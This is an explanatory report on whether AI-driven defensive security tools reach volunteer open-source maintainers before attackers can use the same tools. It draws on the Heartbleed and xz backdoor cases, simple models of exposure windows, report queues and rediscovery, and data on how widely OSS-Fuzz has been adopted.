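# Whether AI security tools reach under-resourced software maintainers before attackers can exploit the gap

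## Critical software kept up by a few people

Open-source software has published source code that anyone may read, change and build into something else. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, writes that phones, cars, cloud services and AI platforms contain it, and cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software without it.

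Maintainers look after this code by reviewing proposed changes, fixing faults and publishing releases. Some do this as employees of large companies, but many are volunteers, and a project that a large part of the internet relies on may have only one or two maintainers. Security specialists have worried about this for more than a decade, and their worry grew in 2026, when AI models began to find flaws in open-source code faster than maintainers could fix them. The same models can help people build attacks.

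### How one library ends up in thousands of products

A library is code that does one job for other programs. OpenSSL, a library that dates from 1998, sets up the encrypted connections that browsers, mail servers and private networks use. Encryption code is hard to write and easy to get subtly wrong, so the author of a web server uses OpenSSL instead of writing a substitute. The makers of a Linux distribution (a packaged version of the Linux operating system, such as Debian or Ubuntu) bundle the web server with the library. A manufacturer then builds a printer or a security camera on that bundle. Everyone in the chain inherits the code they build on, mostly without inspecting it. The original project is "upstream" of all of them.

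OpenSSL's reach became visible in April 2014, when its team disclosed a serious flaw known as Heartbleed. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the internet for systems that still had the flaw and identified 74 sets of affected devices and software packages, including video-conference systems, network drives, firewalls, printers, cameras and a till system for pizzerias. They matched products by hand and kept only clear matches, so the true number was higher. Most pizzeria owners had probably never heard of OpenSSL, and manufacturers are often not much better informed. They could check a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components inside a program, but according to Zorz the vast majority of open-source applications do not come with one.

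Few of these users pay, and the licence does not require them to. If one company funds a security review, its competitors get the improved code for free. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Lawfare quotes a complaint from the JavaScript community that small teams and single developers maintain projects for commercial companies that give very little back.

OpenSSL in 2014 was an extreme case. According to MIT Technology Review's *Where's the Next Heartbleed Bug Lurking*, it had 11 developers, who donated much of their time. The foundation that handled its contracts employed one developer full-time and had received $2,000 in donations the year before. The programming magazine ACM Queue calculated that those donations paid for about 20 hours a year of a good programmer's attention to more than half a million lines of code. At the foundation's consulting rate of $250 an hour, they would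 have paid for eight hours.

The famous $2,000 figure is a little misleading, because the foundation got most of its income from contract work. In April 2014 it held about $100,000 in signed contracts that nobody was free to carry out, and it turned down some clients even when they offered to pay more. OpenSSL was short of people who knew the code well enough to be trusted with it, and donations could not quickly fix that. The contracts it could staff mostly paid for particular features, and very few paid for code review, security or the routine work of publishing releases.

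### The life of a flaw

Somebody writes a flaw into the code, and later somebody finds and reports it. The maintainers triage the report by checking whether it is real, how serious the flaw is and whether they already know of it. They then write a fix and release a new version, which everyone who runs the software has to install. For Heartbleed, the dates of nearly every step are well documented.

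| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 31 December 2011 | OpenSSL accepts the faulty code after review |
| | 14 March 2012 | Version 1.0.1 carries it to users |
| Discovery | 21 March 2014 | Neel Mehta of Google finds it; Google fixes its own servers the same day |
| Report and triage | 1 April 2014 | Google tells OpenSSL's core team |
| Rediscovery | 2 April 2014 | Codenomicon, a security firm, finds it independently |
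| Fix and release | 7 April 2014 | OpenSSL publishes version 1.0.1g and a security advisory |
| Installation | 9 April 2014 | About 11% of encrypted sites among the top million are still vulnerable |
| | 4 June 2014 | About 3% still are |

The mistake was small. Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student, contributed a new feature and left out a check on incoming messages. As a result, a stranger on the network could read parts of a server's memory, which might hold passwords or private encryption keys. Seggelmann told The Register (2014) that the OpenSSL developer who reviewed the code had also missed the error. The code was then public for more than two years, and none of the banks, governments and security researchers who used it reported a problem.

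Two groups then independently found the flaw within twelve days of each other. This is called rediscovery, and it is the main danger in keeping a flaw secret while someone repairs it.

People who find a security flaw normally follow coordinated disclosure, reporting it privately and delaying publication so that the maintainers can prepare a fix. The delay is usually at most 90 days, which the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) calls the industry standard. A 90-day delay from Google's report to OpenSSL would have lasted until 30 June 2014, but OpenSSL published after six days because a second report had shown that the flaw would not stay secret.

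Durumeric and colleagues found that news of the OpenSSL flaw had spread privately among well-connected firms before it was public. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had the fix on 31 March, a day before the OpenSSL team heard of the flaw. Akamai, a similar company, had it on 4 April. Several Linux distributions got less than a day's warning, while Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper learned of the flaw at the same time as everyone else, including attackers.

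Once a flaw is public, it normally has a record in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a shared public catalogue that gives each flaw a number, a short description and a list of affected versions, so that different people can be sure they mean the same flaw. Heartbleed is CVE-2014-0160. A separate system scores severity from 0 to 10. Heartbleed's score is 7.5, which is "high" but below the "critical" threshold of 9, although the security writer Bruce Schneier called the flaw catastrophic. A forecast that counts only critical CVE records would therefore leave it out. A CVE record does not establish that anybody has attacked the flaw or that a fix exists.

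A zero-day is a flaw that attackers know about before a fix exists. An n-day is a flaw that is public or already fixed but still present on systems that have not been updated. A zero-day can later become an n-day. Somebody has to find a zero-day before it can be fixed, whereas the fix for an n-day already exists and people need to install it.

The known damage from Heartbleed came after the flaw was made public. Durumeric and colleagues found no attacks before the announcement in traffic recordings from four sites. Afterwards they saw attempts from almost 700 sources, the first in under 24 hours. Some researchers believed that attackers had used the flaw months earlier, but a harmless scanning program could have left the same traces in the server logs. On 8 April, the day after the announcement, someone used Heartbleed to steal the social insurance numbers of 900 people from the Canada Revenue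 Agency. About a week after the announcement, attackers used it against Community Health Systems, an American hospital chain, and stole the records of 4.5 million patients.

The hundred most popular websites all had the fix within 48 hours. Among the top million, patching slowed sharply after two weeks, and in July 2019 the search engine Shodan still counted 91,063 vulnerable devices. Installing the fix did not always make a site safe, because an attacker might already have copied its private key. Of the sites still vulnerable two days after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates (the files that prove a site's identity) within a month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless. When the researchers wrote to the operators of the remaining vulnerable servers, in two waves so that they could compare the groups, patching rose by 47%.

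The key interval throughout is the exposure window, the time when attackers can exploit a flaw and running systems still lack the fix. OpenSSL's small team finished its part of the work in six days. Most of the observable window came afterwards, on machines the team didn't know about. The window is longer for software built from many open-source parts because, as Zorz notes, each part needs its own patch and new release, one after another.

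### Telling which projects are critical and which are under-resourced

The obvious way to judge whether a project is critical is to count how many other packages depend on it, directly or through a chain. Public package registries make this easy, but the count leaves out private code and copies inside devices such as printers and cameras. It can also miss dependencies that Linux distributions add, as it would have with xz Utils, a file-compression tool with its own library. OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely, does not itself use xz. But Debian, Ubuntu and Fedora modified OpenSSH to load another component, which in turn loaded the xz library. A dependency count based on the original projects would have missed this connection.

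The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, and researchers at Harvard used a different method in their censuses of widely used packages. They ranked open-source libraries by use, based on data from companies that scan their customers' code. These scans cover private code, which registries cannot do, but the results depend on who buys the scans. They also rank the libraries inside business applications better than the low-level parts of an operating system. No careful count is needed to see that some projects are widely used. PHP, a programming language, runs nearly 70% of websites, and Quintin (2026) writes in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that a small number of volunteers maintain it in their free time.

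It is harder to tell whether a project is under-resourced, meaning that it has too little paid or volunteer time for its security work. The number of active maintainers is a start, but it depends on who counts as one. For OpenSSL in 2014, the number could be 11 (the whole team), four (the core developers) or one (the only person working on it full time). The number of recent changes is a worse measure, since a mature library may need few. Paid hours would be the best measure if they covered only security work, but projects seldom publish them.

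A forecaster who needs a yes-or-no rule could call a widely used project under-resourced if at most two people have reviewed changes or published releases in the past year, or if nobody has paid hours set aside for security. OpenSSL in 2014 meets the second condition, although its headcount looks passable, and xz meets both. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* that nearly half of critical open-source software relies on one or two low-paid maintainers. That figure could change a good deal with a different list of critical projects or a different definition of low pay.

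Surveys of maintainers give a steadier number, though for a slightly different question. Tidelift's *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* covers a mid-2024 survey with more than 400 replies. The unpaid share was also 60% a year earlier, in Tidelift's *Despite increasing demands, most maintainers still don't get paid for their work*. In that earlier survey, 23% of respondents called themselves semi-professional and 13% professional.

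Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security* breaks the 2024 figure down further: 44% of respondents were unpaid and would have liked pay, 16% were unpaid and did not want it, and 24% did maintenance as part of a salaried job. In Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real*, 38% of maintainers say the pay is too low to make the work worthwhile, up from 32% in the previous survey.

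Tidelift's business was paying maintainers on behalf of corporate customers, so it had an interest in the result. Its respondents were also self-selected. More importantly, the survey counts maintainers, and 60% of maintainers may look after much more or much less than 60% of the software that matters. A grant will not get more time from the 16% who do not want money, though a tool that saved them work might.

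### One tired maintainer

Lasse Collin designed the xz file format with some help between 2005 and 2008, and was still running the project more or less alone in 2021. That October, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending small, useful changes. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces what followed through the project's public mailing list. From April 2022, other accounts complained that Collin was slow and should hand over the project. These accounts appear nowhere else on the internet and were probably fake. In June, Collin replied that long-term mental health issues had limited what he could do, and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". One of the accounts expressed sympathy but again asked him to hand it over.

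Collin had no obvious reason to suspect Jia Tan, who was the only person offering to help and whose help was good. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published a first release. Two days later, Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's free service for automatically testing open-source code, so that it kept working but sent its bug reports for xz to the attacker.

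In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of xz containing a backdoor, a hidden way for its author to run commands on affected servers. That version reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. Five weeks later Andres Freund, a developer outside the project, investigated why remote logins were using so much processor time and traced the cause to xz. He reported the backdoor publicly in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). If the logins had been a little faster, the backdoor might well have reached the stable versions that most servers run.

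Heartbleed was an accident that better review might have caught. In the xz case, the attacker spent two years exploiting one maintainer's exhaustion to become the reviewer. Officials at CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote afterwards that the burden of security should not fall on an individual maintainer. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they wanted companies that use open-source software to contribute money or developers' time.

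Two years later, AI has made finding flaws much easier. By June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws found by its models to 281 open-source projects, and the maintainers had fixed 97. The number is low partly because many of the reports were recent, but a person like Collin still had to read every one. AI tools could take over some of that reading, draft fixes and check contributions from strangers. They could also help an attacker find the next flaw first, or write more convincing emails than those sent in support of Jia Tan. Will defensive AI tools help these maintainers before attackers can use AI against them?

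## Turning the question into quantities that can be measured

For a single flaw on a single machine, whether help comes in time depends on two dates. Call U the date on which attackers can first use the flaw, and I the date on which the machine gets the fix. Then

exposure window = max(0, I − U)

The "max(0, …)" sets negative results to zero, because a machine that had the fix before anyone could attack it had no exposure.

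The first recorded Heartbleed attacks came within a day of the announcement, so we can set U at 8 April 2014. Google had fixed its own servers on 21 March, so its I − U is −18 days and its window is zero. A site that updated on 4 June had a window of 57 days. Devices that Shodan still counted as vulnerable in July 2019 had been open for more than five years. Because each machine has its own window, a forecast should specify which machine it is about, such as the median one or the one that brings the updated share to 90%.

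U is the less certain date, because the first recorded attack shows only that U was no later than that day. If the researchers who suspected earlier use of Heartbleed were right, U moves back by months, and even Google's servers were exposed to attack for a while. Windows measured from the first recorded attack are therefore minimum estimates.

### The delays inside each date

I is the day a friendly finder discovers the flaw plus the delays that follow, in order: reporting it, waiting for a maintainer to open the report, triage, writing and testing the fix, publishing a release, repackaging by distributions and manufacturers, and installation. With Heartbleed, everything up to the release took 17 days, and installation took from hours to years.

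U depends on the shorter of two routes. Attackers can find the flaw themselves while it is still secret, or they can wait until an advisory or a fix makes it public. Either way, they then need time to build an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, used the records of a private group that built exploits between 2002 and 2016. Skilled people working by hand took a median of 22 days to build each exploit, and one in ten exploits took more than 90. In August 2025, Murphy and Stone reported in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that one of them had exploited several serious flaws within hours, using the public descriptions, the projects' histories of changes and Claude Sonnet 3.5, an AI model several generations behind today's.

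If building an exploit takes hours, then on the public route U comes almost immediately after the release. The window is therefore roughly the time from release to installation, and any delay before the release cancels out of the formula. If a maintainer takes a year to fix a flaw, the delay matters only if an attacker finds the flaw or somebody publishes it before the fix is ready.

### The queue

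Suppose reports reach a project at a rate of *a* per week and its maintainers clear *c* per week. If *a* is larger than *c* and the project started with an empty inbox, the backlog after *t* weeks is (*a* − *c*)*t*. A report that arrives at that point waits (*a* − *c*)*t*/*c* weeks while the maintainers clear the reports ahead of it.

A hypothetical project gets 10 reports a week (a). Each needs 6 hours of work, and the maintainers have a combined 20 hours a week, so they can handle 20/6, or about 3.3, reports a week (c). After 26 weeks the backlog is 6.67 × 26, or about 173 reports, and a new report will wait 52 weeks. After t weeks the wait is (a/c − 1)t. Here a is three times c, so every week adds two weeks to the wait. In the seventh week the wait passes 90 days, the usual limit for coordinated disclosure. From then on, finders who keep to the deadline will publish flaws that no maintainer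 has looked at, and attackers can use the published details before a fix exists.

A tool that halved the work to 3 hours a report would cut the wait after 26 weeks from 52 weeks to 13. At 2 hours a report, the queue would stop growing, but the existing backlog would remain. If AI also doubled the number of reports to 20 a week, handling them at 3 hours each would take 60 hours a week, the same as before the tool.

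Real maintainers do not always work through reports in order. If only one report in ten is serious, and maintainers could recognise it at a glance, the serious ones would take 6 hours a week and would hardly wait. So a tool that sorts reports reliably may help more than one that speeds up every step. But triage is mostly the work of recognising serious reports, and a maintainer who cannot trust the tool's sorting still has to read everything.

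Because reports come in bunches, a project can have a queue even when a is below c. With random arrivals and random handling times, the textbook result is that a report spends an average of 1/(c − a) weeks in the system. This time rises steeply as a approaches c. At c = 3.33, it is about five days when a = 2 and three weeks when a = 3.

### The race

While a flaw is waiting, an attacker may rediscover it. Let W be the time in years between the friendly discovery and the fix, and r the rate at which attackers rediscover such a flaw, per year. If r stays constant, the chance that an attacker gets there before the fix is

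1 − e^(−rW)

where e is about 2.718. The reasoning is to cut W into many short slices. In each slice the chance of rediscovery is r times the length of the slice, and the chance of getting through all of them without one shrinks towards e^(−rW). When rW is small, the whole expression is close to rW itself.

The rate r is hard to estimate, and the two main studies, both from 2017, disagree about it. Ablon and Bogart studied the private group's 207 exploits and found that outsiders had discovered and published 5.76% of the underlying flaws within a year, and 0.87% within 90 days. The one-year figure gives an r of about 0.06 a year. But they also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, which at a constant rate implies an r of 1/6.9, or about 0.145, more than twice as high. Part of the gap probably comes from the sample, because the lifespan estimate used only 127 exploits and left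 out, for example, flaws that nobody had publicly discovered but that had vanished when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) instead counted how often two separate parties reported the same flaw to the software's developers. Of 2,679 mostly high-severity flaws, 12.7% had at least one such duplicate. The share was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14% for Firefox, 21.9% for the Android phone system and 3.5% for OpenSSL. A first version of the paper had higher figures, which Naked Security reported as 15% to 20% within a year. The researchers revised them after learning that Google's automatic testing had generated many of Chrome's duplicates. More than 60% of the rediscovery in Chrome and Android happened in the first month, so r was not constant. Android's first-month rediscovery rate of 13.9% corresponds to an r of 1.8 a year.

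The table applies the formula to each of these rates for three waits: the six days OpenSSL took to fix Heartbleed, the standard 90 days, and the year in the invented queue.

| Where r comes from | r per year | 6 days | 90 days | 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret exploits, share found within a year | 0.06 | 0.1% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Secret exploits, average life | 0.145 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| Android, whole year | 0.25 | 0.4% | 6% | 22% |
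| Android, first month | 1.8 | 3% | 36% | 83% |

The bottom row is worth keeping even though Android's recorded rediscovery levelled off near 22%. People stop reporting a flaw once its fix is public, so the records miss most later rediscoveries, and Herr and colleagues expect their figures to be too low as a result. The first month's figures are least affected. On the other hand, Android's rate may be too high for a file-compression library, which doesn't attract crowds of researchers hoping for a reward. OpenSSL should be the best guide to volunteer projects, but its 3.5% rate comes from only two duplicates among 57 records, and neither is Heartbleed, which two groups are known to have found.

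Neither study observed attackers. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* (the VEP is the American government's procedure for deciding which flaws to keep secret) makes this point about the RAND study, noting that a flaw becoming public is different from an adversary finding it and keeping quiet. The RAND sample also came from a single group, which may look for flaws in places where others don't. A later RAND study by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, still lists uncertainty about lifespans among its key findings.

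All this data also predates AI tools that search code well. Herr and colleagues note that when a tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to use it too. If a friendly researcher and an attacker run similar models over the same public code, they should quickly find many of the same flaws. For a flaw that an AI model found with little effort, a rate near the top of the table is probably too low, and one near the bottom is a poor starting estimate.

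Small chances also add up across a backlog, because an attacker may need only one flaw. Suppose 17 of the invented project's 173 waiting reports describe real, serious flaws, and each waits a year. The chance that an attacker finds at least one of n independent flaws is 1 − e^(−nrW). With n = 17, that is 64% at r = 0.06 and 92% at r = 0.145.

### Two adoption curves

The rates a, c and r all change as AI tools spread. New tools usually spread along an S-shaped curve: a few early users, then a rush, then a slow tail. The simplest formula for one is

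share using the tool at time t = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where m is the month in which half the group has the tool and k is how steeply the curve rises. Draw one curve for attackers and one for maintainers, with time along the bottom. The diffusion lag is the horizontal distance between them, in months: how much later maintainers reach a given share than attackers did. The vertical distance is a poor substitute, because it shrinks to nothing once everybody has the tool, however late the maintainers were.

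The lag depends on the adoption share at which it is measured. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers reach 50% adoption in month 12 with k = 0.25, and maintainers reach it in month 30 with k = 0.1. The lag is 5 months at a share of 10%, 18 months at 50% and 31 months at 90%. Somebody who interviewed only early adopters would conclude that maintainers were close behind attackers. The last tenth of maintainers are likely to be tired and have no time to try a new tool, and they may look after software that everybody uses.

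Comparing equal shares of attackers and maintainers may understate the maintainers' disadvantage, because one attacker with a good tool can search thousands of projects, whereas a maintainer who adopts one mostly protects a single project. In the invented example, 49 months pass between a tenth of attackers having the tool and nine-tenths of maintainers having it. Some adoption curves level off early, which makes the lag at higher shares infinite. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that people had taken up AI faster than the personal computer, with more than half the population using it in some countries but probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Averages over all maintainers could hide a similar split.

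### Whether more searching favours defence

If both sides get the tools, the result depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Rescorla argued that hunting for flaws achieves little, because the flaws a defender finds are probably not ones an attacker would have used. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), accept this when both sides search very little, but show why it stops being true as they search more.

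Let N be the number of flaws in a piece of software, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's, in units such that one unit finds one flaw on average. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is then

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

which is the number of flaws the attacker finds times the fraction that the defender has missed. Take 100 flaws and equal effort on both sides. If each side finds 10, they will mostly be different ones, and the attacker has 10 × 0.9 = 9 zero-days. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and at 100 there is nothing left. So more searching by both sides helps the attacker up to a point and the defender after it.

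For simplicity, the formula assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws, and that twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe relax these assumptions in an appendix and find that the pattern still holds. If automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender does better, because the attacker gains nothing from a flaw the defender has also found. In the race, the same overlap raises r and hurts the defender. The results differ because of timing, since Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. They judged the short-run effect of automation to be ambiguous, but expected defence to win clearly if defenders could one day find most of the flaws in their systems faster than programmers introduced new ones.

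Murphy and Stone object that many defenders will never get that far. The argument applies only to defenders who feel the risk and can increase spending in time, which describes Google but not most companies. They call the rest "trailing-edge organizations", meaning firms with old software and few security staff that are slow to install fixes. In the British government survey they cite, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Such firms got by because attacks took skilled labour and there were too few attackers to target every vulnerable firm. Cheap AI labour removes that protection, and Murphy and Stone expect firms to start spending only after an attack hurts them.

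Their main case is the American credit agency Equifax. On 6 March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, an open-source package for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax's staff updated their systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through it on 13 May and had the records of about 148 million people by the time Equifax noticed on 30 July. Years earlier, auditors had told the company to keep an accurate inventory of its systems. On Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defence had won by March, since the defenders had found the flaw and published a fix.

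### A project with no budget to raise

A volunteer project doesn't fit either account well. A firm that neglects security may change its mind after a breach, because it has customers to lose and money to spend. A volunteer has neither. If attackers break into a hospital through a compression library, the library's maintainer gets a stressful week and a lot of email, but no extra hours to work on the project. Murphy and Stone's objection therefore applies more strongly here than to the firms they wrote about, even if nobody miscalculated the risk.

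The objection is weaker when it comes to finding flaws, though. Garfinkel and Dafoe's "defender" is everyone with an interest in fixing the software, and all of them can read open-source code. Google and Anthropic can search a volunteer's library for flaws without the volunteer's money, time or even consent. D could rise as fast as A for well-known libraries.

The model treats a flaw as gone once a defender finds it. Suppose instead that outsiders do the searching and the project's maintainers can fix only 20 of the 100 flaws in the period. When each side finds 10, the result is unchanged and the attacker has 9 zero-days. When each side finds 50, the attacker has 50 × 0.8 = 40, where the original formula gave 25. When each side finds all 100, the attacker has 80, where the original gave none. The attacker's total never starts to fall, as it did in the original model, because the number of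 fixes is capped at c however large D becomes.

Murphy and Stone did not think writing fixes was the bottleneck. They pointed out that developers had fixed 96.9% of the flaws reported by Project Zero, Google's team of flaw hunters, within its 90-day limit. But that team sends a modest number of careful reports, many of them to large vendors with staff to handle them. Anthropic's reports went to maintainers in a different position, and most of the reported flaws were still unfixed in June 2026.

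Outsiders can raise c too. Herr and colleagues wrote in 2017 that OpenSSL had run on very little money until a few years earlier, so funding did arrive after Heartbleed, as Murphy and Stone would predict for a firm. It arrived because the flaw was famous, and most projects will not have a famous flaw. A maintainer who accepts a stranger's help to raise c also takes the risk that Lasse Collin took with xz.

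## How fast fuzzing spread through OSS-Fuzz

The adoption curves in the last section used invented numbers, but real ones exist for one defensive tool, OSS-Fuzz. Google launched this free service in December 2016 to test open-source software for faults. It uses fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find those that make it fail. Most of the service's records are public, so outside researchers have been able to count the projects that joined, the faults found and the days each fix took.

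### How a fuzzer finds a flaw

Fuzzing dates from 1990, when Miller and colleagues fed random text to 88 programs and crashed more than 24% of them (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026, *Raise or Check?*). Most programs reject invalid input at the first check, so purely random input never reaches the code behind it.

Modern fuzzers get past this by tracking which parts of the program each input reaches. Ding and Le Goues (2021) describe the process in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*. The fuzzer starts with a pool of sample inputs, such as a few small pictures for a program that reads image files. It picks one, changes it slightly (by flipping a single bit, for example) and runs the program on it. If the program fails, the fuzzer reports the input. If the program doesn't fail but runs code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the pool and changes it further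 in later rounds. Over millions of rounds, the pool gains inputs that pass more and more of the program's checks. The share of the code that the inputs have reached is called coverage, and the method is called coverage-guided fuzzing.

A fuzzer detects only failures, and some of the worst flaws do not cause one. Heartbleed leaked a server's memory while the server kept running normally. Developers can expose such flaws by building a test version of the software with sanitizers, which are extra checks that stop the program as soon as it does something it shouldn't. One sanitizer catches reads and writes outside the memory a program has set aside, the kind of mistake behind Heartbleed. Others catch the use of memory the program hasn't filled in yet, or arithmetic with an undefined result.

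For each library, somebody still has to write a fuzz target, a short function that converts the fuzzer's raw bytes into the input the library expects and calls the library with it. A project's fuzz targets together make up its harness. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) reports that a good harness takes considerable effort and knowledge of the program, and that people still write and maintain most harnesses by hand. With a poor harness, the fuzzer runs every day but tests only the library's surface and finds little, so from the outside the library looks much like one with no flaws.

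Large companies could afford this work long before volunteers could. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023) cites a Microsoft case study of a fuzzer that found a third of all the bugs discovered in Windows 7, even though Microsoft ran it after all its other checks. Volunteers got a comparable free service in 2016, seven years after Windows 7 went on sale and 26 years after Miller's experiment.

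### From enrolment to a private report

OSS-Fuzz accepts only established projects with "a critical impact on infrastructure and user security". Google decides case by case, considering how exposed the software is to remote attack and how many users and other projects depend on it. *OSS Scanner* reprints this entry rule, which Anthropic borrowed in 2026 for its own scanning service.

The source code must be public, and somebody must supply the fuzz targets and the instructions for building the software, as Shirai, Nourry and colleagues (2026), in *Does Programming Language Matter?*, explain. Outsiders sometimes do this on a project's behalf. From then on the process is automatic:

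1. OSS-Fuzz builds the current version of the software, by default once a day.
2. ClusterFuzz, a system that spreads the work over many machines, runs the fuzzers on it.
3. When an input makes the program fail, ClusterFuzz checks whether it already knows the bug and cuts the input down to the smallest version that still triggers it.
4. It then tests older versions, halving the interval each time, until it has narrowed down when the bug came in.
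5. It files a report that only the project's members can see.
6. It keeps re-running the failing input, and marks the bug as fixed once the program survives.

An OSS-Fuzz bug report becomes public 30 days after the fix or 90 days after discovery, whichever comes first. Security bugs also go into OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities.

These reports take maintainers much less work to triage than a stranger's email, because each comes with an input that makes the program fail. But Keller and colleagues note that some reports concern situations that could never arise in real use, and Ding and Le Goues classed 13% of the bugs they studied as flaky, meaning the input did not reliably reproduce the failure.

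Google also pays for some of the set-up work. Five months after the launch, it acknowledged in *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) that writing fuzz targets and fixing the findings was a lot to ask of maintainers who might be working in their spare time. It offered $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for an "ideal" integration. The maximum was ten times what OpenSSL's foundation received in donations in the year before Heartbleed. To earn the full amount, a project had to keep its fuzz targets in its own repository, cover more than 80% of its code and run the targets in its regular testing, with the last $5,000 at Google's discretion. Görz and colleagues describe easier terms, under which Google rewards a coverage gain of at least 10% or total coverage above 50%.

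### Counting the projects

Counts of enrolled projects come from Google's announcements, the service's home page and researchers who did their own counting. *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) both include such counts. Three Google employees co-wrote the first paper.

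| Date | Projects | New projects a year since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 47 | about 110 (since launch) | Google |
| October 2020 | 316 | about 80 | Ding and Le Goues |
| June 2021 | 500 | about 280 | Google |
| July 2022 | 650 | about 140 | Google |
| August 2023 | 1,000 | about 320 | Zhang and colleagues |
| November 2024 | over 1,250 | about 200 | Zhang and colleagues |
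| January 2025 | 1,288 | too close to say | Shirai and colleagues |
| August 2025 | 1,320 | about 55 | Kato and colleagues |
| September 2025 | 1,311 | too close to say | Shirai and colleagues |

The slump to 80 a year and the jump to 280 are probably not real. Ding and Le Goues counted only projects with public bug reports, so they missed any that had joined but had no public reports yet. Google's figures for May 2017 and June 2021, on either side of theirs, give an average of about 110 a year.

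Google's *OSS-Fuzz* home page credits the service with helping to fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs "across 1,000 projects" as of May 2025. Researchers had counted 1,288 enrolled projects that January, but Google's figure covers only projects where something was fixed. When Shirai and colleagues collected the issue reports for their 2025 study, 1,125 projects had at least one marked as fixed, which rounds down to Google's figure. Google also updates the page only occasionally, so a paper that copies the number may be repeating an old one. Keller and colleagues give "over 550" for April 2022, three months before the page showed 650.

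There is no new count of enrolled projects for 2026. Papers from February and October 2026 still use totals from September and August 2025. If enrolment has continued at the 2025 pace of roughly 35 to 55 projects a year, the total in December 2026 is between 1,350 and 1,400.

The counts do trace an S-shaped curve. OSS-Fuzz had a tenth of its August 2025 total of 1,320 projects around the middle of 2018, half by July 2022 and nine-tenths around the middle of 2024. (The first and last dates are linear interpolations between the rows.) Going from a tenth to nine-tenths took about six years, which means a steepness k of about 0.06 a month in the adoption formula from the last section. Even the invented maintainers, who were meant to be slow, had a k of 0.1.

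Google's rewards don't explain the timing of enrolment very well, since Google was offering them by May 2017 but enrolment grew fastest in 2022 and 2023. The flattening in 2025 could mean that OSS-Fuzz has run out of eligible projects, or only of eligible projects with somebody willing to write the fuzz targets.

### The share of critical projects that fuzzing reaches

To decide between those explanations, a forecaster needs to know how many projects are eligible. The entry rule calls for a judgement about each project, so it doesn't yield a number, and the denominator has to be an assumption. It can hardly be below 2,000, given that more than 1,300 projects are already in and about 200 a year were still joining in 2024. At the other end, a Linux distribution such as Debian packages tens of thousands of programs and libraries, most of which nobody would call critical infrastructure. A central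 guess of 5,000, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two, gives these shares:

| Eligible projects (assumed) | Enrolled (1,311) | Enrolled, with ten or more bugs found (563) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 66% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 26% | 11% |
| 10,000 | 13% | 6% |

The right-hand column is there because enrolment does not guarantee useful testing. Shirai and colleagues (2026) found that only 563 of the 1,311 projects had ten or more resolved bug reports. They argue that a fuzzer which runs for a long time and finds almost nothing probably has a faulty set-up or shallow targets. But some of the other 748 projects had only just joined, and a few may contain very good code, so the right-hand column is a low estimate of effective coverage and the middle column is a high one.

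Coverage is also uneven across programming languages. OSS-Fuzz officially supports C, C++, Rust, Go, Python, Java and JavaScript, but C++ projects account for 77% of the bugs in the 2026 study. Only two JavaScript projects had enough bugs to qualify, and the researchers dropped the language from their analysis. Fuzzing is also uncommon in Go. Shirai and colleagues cite a survey of 11,341 Go projects in which fuzz tests made up 3.15% of all test functions.

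### Slow to find, quick to fix

Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 public bug reports on 316 projects, dated from May 2016 to October 2020. The median bug took 5 days to detect and another 5.3 days to fix, and 90% of the fixes arrived within the 90-day limit.

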